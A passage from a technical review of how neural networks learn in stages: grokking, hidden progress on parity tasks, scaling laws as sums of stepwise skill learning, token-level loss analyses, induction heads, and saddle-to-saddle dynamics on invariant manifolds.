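They then analyzed the trained network and found that it added angles at five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Scores of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), with k set to these frequencies, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in its outputs. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse. Removing everything else from the outputs reduced the loss by 70 percent, which is strong evidence that the network used these waves to compute its answers.

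They used the five frequencies to define two progress measures, quantities that change before the behaviour does. Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the relevant waves at those frequencies. It falls as the wave mechanism becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing those waves, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them for the pairs it had memorized.

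| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The ordinary training and test losses barely moved during the 8,000 epochs in which the mechanism formed. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the sudden improvement came during cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. Until then, the memorizing weights could still make the network answer incorrectly for an unseen pair, even though the waves favoured the right answer.

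This plateau differs from those in saddle-to-saddle theory because the training loss was already close to zero, so the network was not stuck near a saddle point with a large training error left to reduce. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, which suggests that weight decay drove it. The progress measures also combine all five frequencies, so one cannot tell from them whether the frequencies were learned together or one after another.

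He and colleagues found a related sequence with p = 23 and 75 percent of the pairs used for training. Several frequencies grew inside each neuron during memorization, and weight decay later removed all but the dominant one. Early in training, test accuracy fell from 5 percent to zero. The network was fitting pairs whose reverse was also in the training set, such as 7 + 4 and 4 + 7, at the expense of the others.

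Nanda and colleagues' transformers needed weight decay or some other regularization to grok, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simpler setting in which grokking occurs without weight decay. In that setting, a useful feature can be close to its final strength while leftover noise still holds test accuracy down, so learning the feature and reaching high accuracy can happen at different times.

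### Hidden progress on parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, had already found gradual change behind a sudden improvement. They trained networks to learn the product of k unknown inputs among n random signs, like the target x₁x₂x₃ in the work on leap complexity. In most of their 15 main network designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped quickly.

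Training does not seem to find the right inputs by random search. Such a search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and only a little on which random examples the network saw.

The gradient contains a weak signal from the first step. Suppose a single ReLU neuron has five inputs, all its weights equal 1, and training rewards correlation with x₁x₂. Averaged over all inputs, gradient descent raises the weights on x₁ and x₂ at a rate of 0.19 and lowers the other three at a rate of 0.06. The neuron cannot compute the product, but its weights already begin to single out the two relevant inputs. Barak and colleagues call this difference in gradient between relevant and irrelevant inputs a Fourier gap. For this kind of neuron with n inputs, k of them relevant, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting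 it through the noise takes roughly n^(k−1) examples.

They also proved that a plateau occurs in an idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of inputs. If the weights start equal, every relevant weight follows dw/dt = w^(k−1), the equation for a k-layer linear network near the origin. With k = 4 and 100 inputs per block, on the order of 1 percent of training remains once the error falls below 49 percent.

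In ordinary networks, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training grew during the plateau and distinguished networks that were learning the parity from networks trained on noise. The parity networks also showed grokking when trained with weight decay on a small, reused set of examples.

### What an observer had to know

A sudden change in accuracy can therefore follow a gradual change inside the network, but researchers have to know what to measure to see the gradual change. Restricted and excluded loss required the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified by hand in the finished network. Barez and colleagues say researchers usually work this way, analysing the completed mechanism and then applying the measure to earlier checkpoints. This approach can reconstruct how a known mechanism formed, but it is much less useful for noticing an unknown one during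 training. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict from their measures when the jump in accuracy would come.

Although Barak and colleagues' weight-movement measure comes from a theory of how networks learn parities, using it does not require knowing which inputs matter. It shows that something is growing, but not what the network will be able to do.

Later work has tried to detect hidden progress without a known mechanism. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports measures that do this for parities, modular addition and other group operations without analysing the particular task, though they are harder to relate to the algorithm. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a rise in the curvature of the loss, at right angles to the main path of training, that begins 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy improves. Blocking movement in those directions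 prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner. An observer could use such a signal to choose which checkpoints to examine, but would still have to work out what mechanism had formed.

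## Language-model pretraining and its smooth loss curve

The loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly during pretraining, the long first run in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average over many tokens approaches a floor along a power law, so each doubling of training time removes about the same fraction of the loss still above the floor. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law, and similar laws relate the loss to the amount of data and the size of the model. A power law has no plateaus or sudden drops, so if language models learn in steps, averaging over tokens must smooth them out.

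### How steps can add up to a power law

Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, that the model learns each one in a single step, and that the kth most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1). Suppose also that the learning time is inversely proportional to this frequency, just as it is to the strength of a mode in the two-layer linear network. The model then learns skill k at a time proportional to k^(a+1). By time T it has learned the first K skills, where K is proportional to T^(1/(a+1)). The remaining loss comes from all the others:

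Σ_{k>K} k^−(a+1) ≈ K^(−a)/a, which is proportional to T^(−a/(a+1)).

With a = 1, for example, the three most common skills account for 61, 15 and 7 percent of the data. If the model learns the first at time 1 and the initial loss is 1, the rest follows:

| Skills learned | Time | Remaining loss | Share of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.058 | 9% |
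| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

Each hundredfold increase in time reduces the loss about tenfold, as expected from an exponent of 1/2. The first few drops would be obvious on a training curve, but the hundredth would not.

Later steps also overlap. If each skill follows the sigmoid of a single mode, its rise lasts a fixed fraction of the wait before it, while the gap to the next skill is a shrinking fraction of that wait. Suppose a = 1 and every skill starts at a millionth of its final strength. The fifth skill is then 90 percent learned before the sixth is 10 percent learned, but the sixth is not yet 90 percent learned when the seventh reaches 10 percent. Starting from a millionth of a millionth only delays the first such overlap to the thirteenth skill.

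### Many parity tasks in one network

Michaud and colleagues proposed this explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assumed that skills come in discrete units called quanta, that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and that how often each is needed to predict the data follows a power law. They tested the idea on multitask sparse parity, where each input consists of control bits that select one of many tasks, followed by random bits. Each task has its own small subset of the random bits, and the network must determine whether that subset contains an odd number of ones. The loss on each task dropped abruptly at a different time, while the total loss fell smoothly. However, their theory assumed the abrupt drops rather than deriving them from how a network trains.

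Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) gave a derivation for a simplified model in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. The model's output is Σ a_k b_k g_k, where the function g_k gives the right parity for task k and zero for every other task. Each example belongs to exactly one task, so the tasks do not interfere, and each pair of weights follows the two-weight equations. The strength of skill k, a_k b_k, therefore grows along a sigmoid, at a speed proportional to the task's frequency p_k.

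The simplified model starts with the functions g_k and only has to scale them, whereas a real network must also learn which bits matter. To account for this, Nam and colleagues slowed the model's learning by a factor of 22, a constant they fitted to a network trained on a single task. With no further fitting, the model predicted roughly when a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons would begin to learn each of five tasks. The real network took longer to finish learning each task than the model predicted, because several neurons contributed to each skill and grew at different rates, making the skill's learning curve a sum of several sigmoids. They also trained a transformer on tasks with a = 0.9. The time at which skill k reached 5 percent of its full strength grew as k^(a+1), as predicted.

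Similar counting gives the other scaling laws. A model with room for only N skills never learns the rarer ones, so its final loss falls as N^(−a). With D training examples, the model learns the skills common enough to appear in them, and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). If computation C is proportional to T × N, the lowest loss for a given C comes from training just long enough to learn the Nth skill, and that loss falls as C^(−a/(a+2)). For a = 0.6, the exponents are 0.38 for time and data, 0.6 for model size and 0.23 for computation.

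These exponents barely depend on the sigmoid shape. The derivation for training time requires only that the loss on skill k depend on the product of T and p_k. If each skill improved exponentially from the first step, with no plateau, as in a one-layer linear model, the total loss would follow a power law with the same exponent. The theory therefore shows that stepwise learning is compatible with a smooth loss curve, but a smooth curve is not evidence of stepwise learning.

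### Sharp steps when the skills share every example

In natural text, one sentence calls for many skills at once. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, analysed a case closer to this, in which every example involves every skill. The target is a sum of neurons,

f(x) = Σ a_p σ(v_p·x),

with Gaussian inputs, perpendicular directions v_p and strengths a_p proportional to p^(−β). The function σ is even, and its lowest Hermite component has degree four or more. A small neuron in the trained network therefore gets only a weak signal about any v_p, and it waits a long time before it grows.

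The main theorem covers a two-layer network that starts from tiny weights and trains on one fresh example per step. The neuron that will learn direction p stays tiny and almost unaligned with p for nearly all of the time before it learns p. It then turns toward p and grows, which in high dimensions takes a vanishing fraction of that time. Once the network has learned a direction, that direction drops out of the error, which lets other neurons learn the remaining ones. At any time the loss is close to the sum of a_p² over the directions not yet learned, so it falls in many small steps that together look like a power law.

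The order in which directions are learned depends on the neurons' random initial overlaps with them as well as on their strengths. If the lowest degree is four, a neuron that starts with twice the overlap with its direction needs a quarter of the time to learn it. The theorem limits the number of directions to at most a small power of the input dimension. It also assumes the directions are perpendicular, and skills in language are unlikely to be exactly so. Even so, the theorem shows that sharp steps don't depend on giving each skill its own examples, which rules out one possible objection to the simpler model.

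The exponent of the loss curve alone does not determine the sizes of the skills. In Ren and colleagues' model with β = 1, the drops in the loss shrink as p^(−2), just as they do in the parity model with a = 1. But they find that the network learns direction p at a time proportional to p, not p², so the loss falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T. Inferring the sizes from a measured exponent requires knowing how learning speed depends on size, which nobody knows for language.

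### The losses on single tokens

No one has a list of the skills in natural text, so a direct test needs some other unit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, used individual tokens in their contexts. They saved the loss on each token of a fixed validation set throughout training and fitted it with

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ/(1 + e^(λ(t−τ))).

Here τ is the token's learning time, Δ the size of its drop and λ the sharpness. The main run used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code.

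Tokens differed mainly in when they were learned. When Wang and colleagues aligned the curves by learning time, the average drop had nearly the same shape for tokens learned early and tokens learned late. The learning times had a long tail, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. To test whether this spread explains the aggregate curve, they gave every token the same average drop at its own learning time. The result closely matched the rate at which the real loss fell.

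The reconstruction also worked across different amounts of data (50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens) and different model sizes (60 runs of models from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters). These results concern scaling more than training dynamics, because each point comes from a separate run, and a token's "learning time" in the model-size comparison is the model size at which it becomes predictable.

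A token's loss fell at a similar point in three runs with different seeds, so the timing was not random. On average, the models learned books, papers and general web text first and code last. They also learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a short context before those that needed a long one.

Wang and colleagues also changed the distribution of difficulty. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with equal numbers of examples at each of ten lengths. The model learned the short expressions first, but the total loss fell in nearly a straight line rather than following a power law. They also resumed training from saved checkpoints and shifted 10 percentage points of the training data towards examples that an earlier run had learned soon after the same checkpoint. The model reached its target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner. The loss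 on individual tokens dropped earlier but no more steeply. A similar change to the mix of real text sped up the fall in validation loss by 11 percent.

This is good evidence that tokens become predictable at different times and that the spread of those times shapes the aggregate loss, but weaker evidence that individual tokens are learned in steps. A sigmoid with a small λ can fit a gradual decline, and any family of curves flexible enough to track each token's loss would also match the average loss. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to extract each token's main drop, not to claim exact logistic dynamics. Their unsmoothed examples do show localized drops in noisy curves, but these are 50 tokens selected for a strong signal.

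The widths of the token drops also differ from what the theory predicts. In the parity model, a skill learned ten times later takes ten times as long to rise. The token drops had about the same width throughout training, which is why one template could represent all of them. So even if the tokens are learned in steps, the steps do not look like those of independent two-weight networks.

### Splitting the loss by direction

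Predicting a token may also require several skills, each learned at a different time. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore split the loss both by example and by direction in weight space. They call the method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

At each of a series of checkpoints, the method computes the directions in which the aggregate loss curves most strongly and keeps those perpendicular to the ones it already has. It later discards any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run. Then, for each example and each direction b, it estimates how much of the change in its loss between two checkpoints came from movement along b. To first order, this is the slope of the example's loss along b multiplied by the distance the weights moved along b, and a second-order term corrects for curvature.

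Suppose the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions, and the loss on some token has slope −2 along the first and +1.5 along the second. The movements contribute −0.2 and +0.15, so the token's loss falls by only 0.05. The ordinary loss curve includes only this net change, so it hardly shows the two larger effects that produced it.

Adding up these contributions over training gives one curve for each example along each direction. The last step clusters these curves, on the assumption that examples whose losses change together rely on the same skill. The clustering is separate for each direction, so one token can belong to several clusters.

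Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a three-layer transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Some output digits require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, which the model learned at different times, but no cluster consisted mainly of carries. They compared four ways of producing the curves, including an older method that allocates the change in loss to individual weights instead of directions:

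| Curves used for clustering | Largest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss allocated to single weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

A breakthrough counts as hidden here if its average starting point comes after step 1,000, when the aggregate loss had already flattened. The first column somewhat favours POLCA, since it reports the best cluster and POLCA has a new chance to find one in each direction. But even in the second direction alone, one cluster consisted of 90 percent carries. Carrying is a real part of the algorithm, and POLCA found it without the researchers specifying it in advance.

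They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, they dropped four along which the average loss rose. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as tokens that follow a punctuation mark. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for appositive noun phrases (as in "Paris, the capital") and rose for similar-looking list items. Several of the loss curves along these directions changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens was smooth. Clusters of ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

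The English results are harder to check than the carrying result because no one knows the correct list of skills. The researchers assigned the final labels by hand after an automatic first pass. For each direction, they also excluded the tokens whose loss rose along it (about half of all tokens) and the outliers that fitted no cluster. The method has so far worked only on small models because it needs curvature calculations and very frequent checkpoints. But unlike the progress measures for modular addition, it does not require researchers to understand the finished mechanism first.

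### Induction heads and syntactic attention

Some steps are large enough to see without such methods. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). After the sequence A B C A B, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier B and predicts C. It usually relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came before. In a short window early in training, these heads formed, the models became much better at using their context, and the training loss showed a small bump.

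To test whether the heads caused the improvement that coincided with their formation, Olsson and colleagues changed when the heads could form. As Barez and colleagues recount, they built the earlier head's contribution into the attention calculation, so that a single layer was enough for the whole circuit. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, and in deeper models the transition came earlier. This is stronger evidence of causation than removing a head from a trained model, which shows only that the model depends on it once trained.

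Later work partly confirms the link. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that these heads form very early in models of any size with at least two layers and several heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares ordinary training with runs that start from the weights of a trained "donor" model. With an English donor, the model that started from the donor's weights had a lead that rose to about 30 percent while it alone had induction heads, and shrank as the ordinary model formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words. But with another donor, the lead peaked at 15 percent before either model had induction heads, so an early advantage can have other causes.

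The same paper shows that the network reliably forms the circuit but uses different heads in different runs, which would make it hard to watch for the circuit in a particular place. Of the ordinary model's 144 heads, 12 became induction heads in at least one of three runs with different seeds, and none did so in all three.

Whether a transition is sharp can also depend on the data and the architecture. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) distinguishes two attention transitions in models with about a billion parameters. The first is the formation of the induction circuit, which reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens in two models trained on the same web text, and after about 6 billion in a model trained on a different collection. The second is the rise of attention sinks, where heads send much of their attention to the first token. In one web-text model, this rise was sharp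 and was half complete after 264 billion tokens. In the other, which uses only some of its weights for each token, it was gradual and was half complete after 419 billion. It was also gradual in the model trained on the different collection.

Syntactic attention was the other early example. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied models that fill in missing words. During a brief window in training, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss dropped steeply at the same time, and the models' grammatical ability improved afterwards.

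*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds a similar change in Pythia-1B, a model that predicts the next token. Its accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. This interval is only 1.4 percent of the 286 billion tokens in the analysis, so the rise looks like a jump on a linear axis. It would look much more gradual on the logarithmic axis common in plots of pretraining, because the number of training tokens grew 31-fold over the interval. A smaller change at 1 billion tokens also suggests that the model learned some kinds of agreement before others.

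### Circuits that form gradually

Other circuits show no clear step. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) traced a circuit that continues common German letter sequences only when an earlier neuron has detected German text. The part that detects German and the parts that continue the sequences formed separately, early in training, and later combined gradually into one circuit. When each part of a mechanism is useful on its own, as these were, the whole can develop without a jump.

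Quirke and colleagues also saw performance on many tasks change at once when the learning-rate warmup ended. An observer could easily mistake this for the formation of a shared mechanism. Many context-detecting neurons also appeared together early in training and later lost that function.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds representations of numbers in language models, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, that are similar to the waves small models use to solve modular addition. It reports that these representations strengthened smoothly from the start of pretraining, and contrasts this with grokking. The contrast partly reflects what was measured, since the waves in Nanda and colleagues' transformer also formed gradually before its accuracy jumped. In transformers trained only on addition, accuracy on nine-digit sums rose smoothly. On three-digit sums, one run with the AdamW optimizer improved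 suddenly, while another with a different seed never generalized.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares the circuits that BLOOM, a multilingual model, uses for verb agreement in different languages at eight points in training. The circuits for some pairs of languages quickly became similar and then stopped changing, while those for other pairs converged gradually.

With so few checkpoints, it is easier to establish the order of changes than to measure how abrupt they were. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) follows parts of a circuit through the training of OLMo-2, a family of models with public checkpoints. The smaller model could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, it learned to withhold a label when none applied. The larger model could already do both at its first checkpoint, and by 630 billion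 tokens it had acquired a third ability, which the smaller model never did. The smaller model's ability to withhold a label may have appeared suddenly, but it could just as well have developed gradually over half a trillion tokens.

### Other mechanisms that produce the same curves

A sudden improvement in behaviour may also come well after the structure behind it has formed, in which case dating the structure by the model's answers would put it too late. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examines how OLMo-2-7B keeps track of several facts in a prompt. After 17 billion tokens, the model chose the right fact among four in 24.9 percent of cases, which is at chance, but an internal code for the order of the facts already explained 29 percent of the variance in the activity under study.

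The loss on a single token can go through a clear S-shaped transition even when the parts of the circuit that predicts it grow steadily. Suppose a model considers 1,000 tokens equally likely until a circuit raises the score of the correct one. The circuit has two parts, each growing from 0 to 1 at a constant rate during training, and it raises the score by 50 times their product. The loss on that token starts at 6.9, falls from 90% to 10% of that value between 12% and 37% of the way through training, and then stays near zero.

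Aggregate curves reveal even less. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, compares models of learning in people, factories and machines, and identifies three sources of power laws:

1. Situations differ in frequency, and a learner masters each one the first time it comes up.
2. Many learners, or many parts of one learner, each improve exponentially but at different rates.
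3. The loss surface has a wide range of curvatures, so gradient descent reduces the error faster in some directions than in others.

The second needs no steps. If the rates are exponentially distributed with mean one, the mean of the curves e^(−rt) is exactly 1/(1 + t), which is a power law at large t. The first does involve steps, but a situation remains unlearned only because it has not yet come up, not because the network is near a saddle point. With suitable frequencies and curvatures, the first and third give the same exponent as the parity model, a/(a+1).

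Novikov concludes that nobody can infer the internal structure of a learning system from its learning curve. This is convincing for a single aggregate curve, including the smooth loss curve of a language model. It applies less to experiments that follow individual tokens or intervene in training. Wang and colleagues' token curves are evidence against a simple mixture of exponentials, which would start to fall immediately, and Olsson and colleagues tested a specific mechanism by changing the attention calculation. But several explanations for why a drop is sudden remain consistent with their results.

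None of these studies of language models shows that training passed near a saddle point. A smoothly falling average loss gives no sign of one, since gradient flow slows down near a saddle. The weights that serve one unlearned skill could still be near a saddle point while the rest of the network keeps improving, as in the parity model. To test this, researchers would have to identify those weights and check whether they stay almost unused through the token's plateau and then grow together as its loss drops, which a sigmoid fitted to the loss cannot show.

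## What the cases share, and when the stages disappear

The solved models differ in their data, their weights and how those weights grow. On most of their plateaus, though, a wide network computes a function that a narrower network of the same design could also compute. Zhang and colleagues, who recorded the six staged loss curves described at the start, explain this by noting that a network's units are interchangeable. Fixed points of a narrow network, where the gradient is zero, reappear in wider ones, and a wide network can behave like a narrow one throughout training. Training stays close to this narrow behaviour when some directions or units grow much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues also use their theory to predict when the stages should disappear.

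### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Take a layer of units whose outputs add up:

f(x) = Σ v_i φ(x; u_i).

Here u_i holds the incoming weights of unit i, v_i is its outgoing weight, and φ is the function that every unit computes. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, in which case u_i contains the key and query weights. Let e(x) be the error y − f(x), E the average over the data, and ∇φ the gradient of φ with respect to the incoming weights. Gradient flow on the squared error then gives

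dv_i/dt = E[e φ(x; u_i)],  du_i/dt = v_i E[e ∇φ(x; u_i)].

The other units affect unit i only through the error.

When a narrow network is at a fixed point, all these rates are zero. If we replace one unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and split its outgoing weight v into λv for one copy and (1 − λ)v for the other, the output does not change, so neither does the error. Each copy's outgoing weight changes at the old rate, and its incoming weights change at λ or 1 − λ times the old rate. These rates are all still zero, so the wider network is also at a fixed point, whatever the value of λ.

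Another way to widen the network is to add a unit whose weights are all zero, if such a unit outputs zero. Fukumizu and Amari discovered both constructions in 2000 for fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues extended them to convolutional and attention layers, and found more fixed points for units with a simpler φ. If doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its output, as in a ReLU neuron, the extra unit's incoming weights can be any positive multiple of an existing unit's. If φ is linear in the incoming weights, they can be any combination of the existing ones. In the simulations, the saddle points that training visited came from adding zero units or units whose weights were multiples or combinations of existing ones, not from plain splitting.

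### When the fixed point is a minimum

Training can leave such a fixed point only if it is a saddle point in the wider network. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out when this is so for split neurons with a smooth activation function σ. Start with a narrow network at a minimum with nonzero loss, split one neuron, and move the incoming weights of the two copies in opposite directions, one by (1 − λ)d and the other by −λd. To first order, the two changes in the output cancel. The loss changes by about

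½ λ(1 − λ) dᵀHd,

where H is v Σ (f(x) − y) σ″(w·x) xxᵀ, summed over the examples, and w and v are the original neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Ding and colleagues call H the inner Hessian.

If dᵀHd is positive for some directions d and negative for others, every split of the neuron gives a saddle point. If it is positive for every d, the split gives a minimum when both copies have a positive share of the outgoing weight, and a saddle point otherwise. If it is negative for every d, the split gives a minimum only when one copy's share is negative. Splitting a neuron at a saddle point always gives another saddle point.

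Training sometimes ends at these minima. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks of one to five hidden neurons on a function of two inputs. When the neurons had no biases, between 10 and 30 percent of runs stopped at a point where two neurons had identical incoming weights and the loss equaled that of a smaller network. Adding biases removed almost all of these minima.

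### Redundant units stay redundant

The equations for v_i and u_i also show how a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one. If two neurons have equal incoming and outgoing weights, the right-hand sides of their equations are identical, so their weights stay equal for the rest of training. One neuron with the same incoming weights and twice the outgoing weight could therefore replace them both.

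Suppose that all of a unit's weights are zero and that φ(x; 0) = 0. Its outgoing weight v_i changes at the rate E[e φ(x; 0)], which is zero. Its incoming weights change at a rate that has v_i as a factor, so they don't change either. The unit's weights therefore stay at zero, whatever the other units do.

Each of these conditions defines an invariant manifold and reduces the effective width by one. Simpler units have more such manifolds:

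| Property of the unit | Redundancy that training preserves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | Two units have equal weights | Any neuron, kernel or head |
| Zero incoming weights give zero output | A unit has only zero weights | Tanh neuron, linear attention head |
| Doubling the incoming weights doubles the output | One unit's weights are a positive multiple of another's | ReLU neuron |
| The output is linear in the incoming weights | One unit's weights are a combination of other units' weights | Linear neuron, linear kernel |

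If a network is at a saddle point with an effective width of one, a small push that breaks exactly one redundancy moves it onto the manifold with an effective width of two. It must stay on that manifold, and it normally settles at a fixed point there, completing one saddle-to-saddle transition. In practice, however, the starting weights are random and break every redundancy at once, so stages appear only if one redundancy breaks much faster than the others.

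### Separation between directions

In a two-layer linear network with small weights, each unit's weights grow along mode k as e^(s_k t), where s_k is the strength of the mode. Zhang and colleagues proved that if all the weights start at about ε, then by the time the weights along the strongest mode reach ordinary size, the rest are only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With ε = 10⁻⁶ and strengths of 3 and 1, this is 10⁻⁴. With strengths of 3 and 2.5, it is 0.1, which is too large to leave a clean stage.

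All the units grow together here. Their random starting weights differ, but the part that grows points in the same direction in every unit, so their weights become nearly proportional. In a linear network, proportional weights form an invariant manifold on which the network has an effective width of one. The network follows this manifold to the best rank-one fit, where the same argument applies to the remaining correlations. This extends silent alignment, the early turning of the weights towards the task, to networks with several outputs.

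### Separation between units

In a linear attention head with separate keys and queries, or a neuron that squares its input, φ is quadratic in the incoming weights. Growth then speeds up as a unit gets larger, and small differences between units become decisive. The simplest equation with this property is

dv/dt = v²,  with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

Suppose that two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009. Their reciprocals, 1,000 and 1,111, both fall by one per unit of time, so the gap of 111 between them never changes. As the larger unit grows, this keeps the smaller one far behind. Under exponential growth, dv/dt = v, it would stay at 90 percent of the larger unit's size:

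| Larger unit | Smaller unit, exponential growth | Smaller unit, quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0047 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.0089 |

The larger unit has grown a thousandfold and the smaller one only tenfold. If nothing else changed, the smaller unit would take off about 111 time units later. The larger unit's final rise from 0.1 to 1 takes only 9, so the two would produce separate drops in the error. In a real network, the smaller unit's delay would be different because the larger unit has already removed part of the error.

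Zhang and colleagues derived the same behaviour for the full quadratic equations, in which each unit has many incoming weights. When one unit reaches ordinary size, the others are still close to their starting size, which is nearly zero. The network is then near another of the invariant manifolds, where all the other units are exactly zero.

According to Zhang and colleagues, separation caused by the data leads to low-rank weights, while separation caused by the starting weights leads to sparse ones. In a linear network, a newly learned mode is spread over all the neurons, so removing any one neuron would slightly weaken everything the network has learned. In the linear attention model, a new component sits in one head, so removing that head would delete it. Someone comparing checkpoints would have to look for a new direction across the whole layer in the linear network, and for a newly active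 head in the linear attention model.

The theory predicts which mechanism applies to other units from the lowest-order nonzero term in the expansion of φ around zero weights. For a neuron that computes z·tanh(z), where z is its weighted input, this term is quadratic. In the simulation, a network of such neurons learned one unit at a time, as predicted. A network of cubing neurons did the same, which supports the conjecture that higher powers also separate units. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so Zhang and colleagues expect it to separate directions.

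### Changing the width, the data and the starting weights

Under these mechanisms, adding units should affect the two cases differently. It should make little difference to a linear network that already has enough units to learn every mode. In linear attention, it should shorten the plateaus, because the random starting values lie closer together with more units.

The simple equation dv/dt = v² gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Among ten numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001, the two largest are about 0.0015 and 0.0010 on average, and units that start at these values take off at about t = 650 and t = 1,000. Among a hundred numbers, the two largest are about 0.0025 and 0.0021, so the units take off sooner and closer together, at about t = 400 and t = 470.

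In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with three modes, of strengths in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3, the loss curves of linear networks hardly changed with width, while the plateaus of linear attention became shorter as they added heads. They used only 10 heads in their main attention example, compared with 50 units in other networks, because more heads would have made the plateaus very short. So a larger model might show fewer visible stages simply because it has more units, even if it ends up learning the same thing.

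They then brought the mode strengths closer together in a linear network with 100 neurons and an attention model with 25 heads, which shortened the plateaus in both. With equal strengths, the linear network lost its later plateaus because nothing separated its modes. The attention model kept several because its heads still started at different sizes.

A test on handwritten digits used real data. Two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons learned to tell two digits apart, and their loss dropped twice. Each drop coincided with the growth of one more singular value in the first layer. For a linear network, the theory identifies one number from the data that governs each plateau, with smaller numbers meaning longer waits:

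| Pair of digits | First plateau | Second plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4.20 | 3.90 |
| 0 and 8 | 5.21 | 5.21 |
| 5 and 7 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| 3 and 5 | 4.62 | 1.38 |

The numbers roughly matched the lengths of the plateaus, and digits that are hard to distinguish, such as 3 and 5, had a longer second plateau. This match is a useful check of the theory because the inputs were neither whitened nor designed for it. But the starting weights were about 10⁻⁶, far smaller than in ordinary training.

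Networks can also learn in stages without small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large, low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation, which put them far from any saddle point but close to an invariant manifold. The loss fell exponentially at first, with no initial plateau, then levelled off and dropped again in S-shaped steps.

Large weights drawn independently at random are almost never close to an invariant manifold of low effective width, so networks that start from them generally do not show the sequence. It fades gradually as the initial weights get larger. At intermediate sizes, the network still learns functions of roughly increasing complexity, but the plateaus are less distinct. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the distance to these manifolds also determines how strongly a network learns features. If so, this distance, rather than the size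 of the weights, would separate lazy from rich training.

### Why tanh networks leave the path

A tanh network with small starting weights at first learns like a linear one, because tanh(z) is close to z when z is small. Its neurons line up and their weights become nearly proportional. In a linear or ReLU network, this would make them act as a single neuron, but tanh neurons do so only while their weights are small. Doubling a tanh neuron's input from 0.01 to 0.02 almost exactly doubles its output, but doubling it from 1 to 2 raises the output only from 0.76 to 0.96. As the weights grow, neurons with different weights start to compute different functions, and training does not keep their weights proportional. Training then does not guide the network towards the saddle point with an effective width of one.

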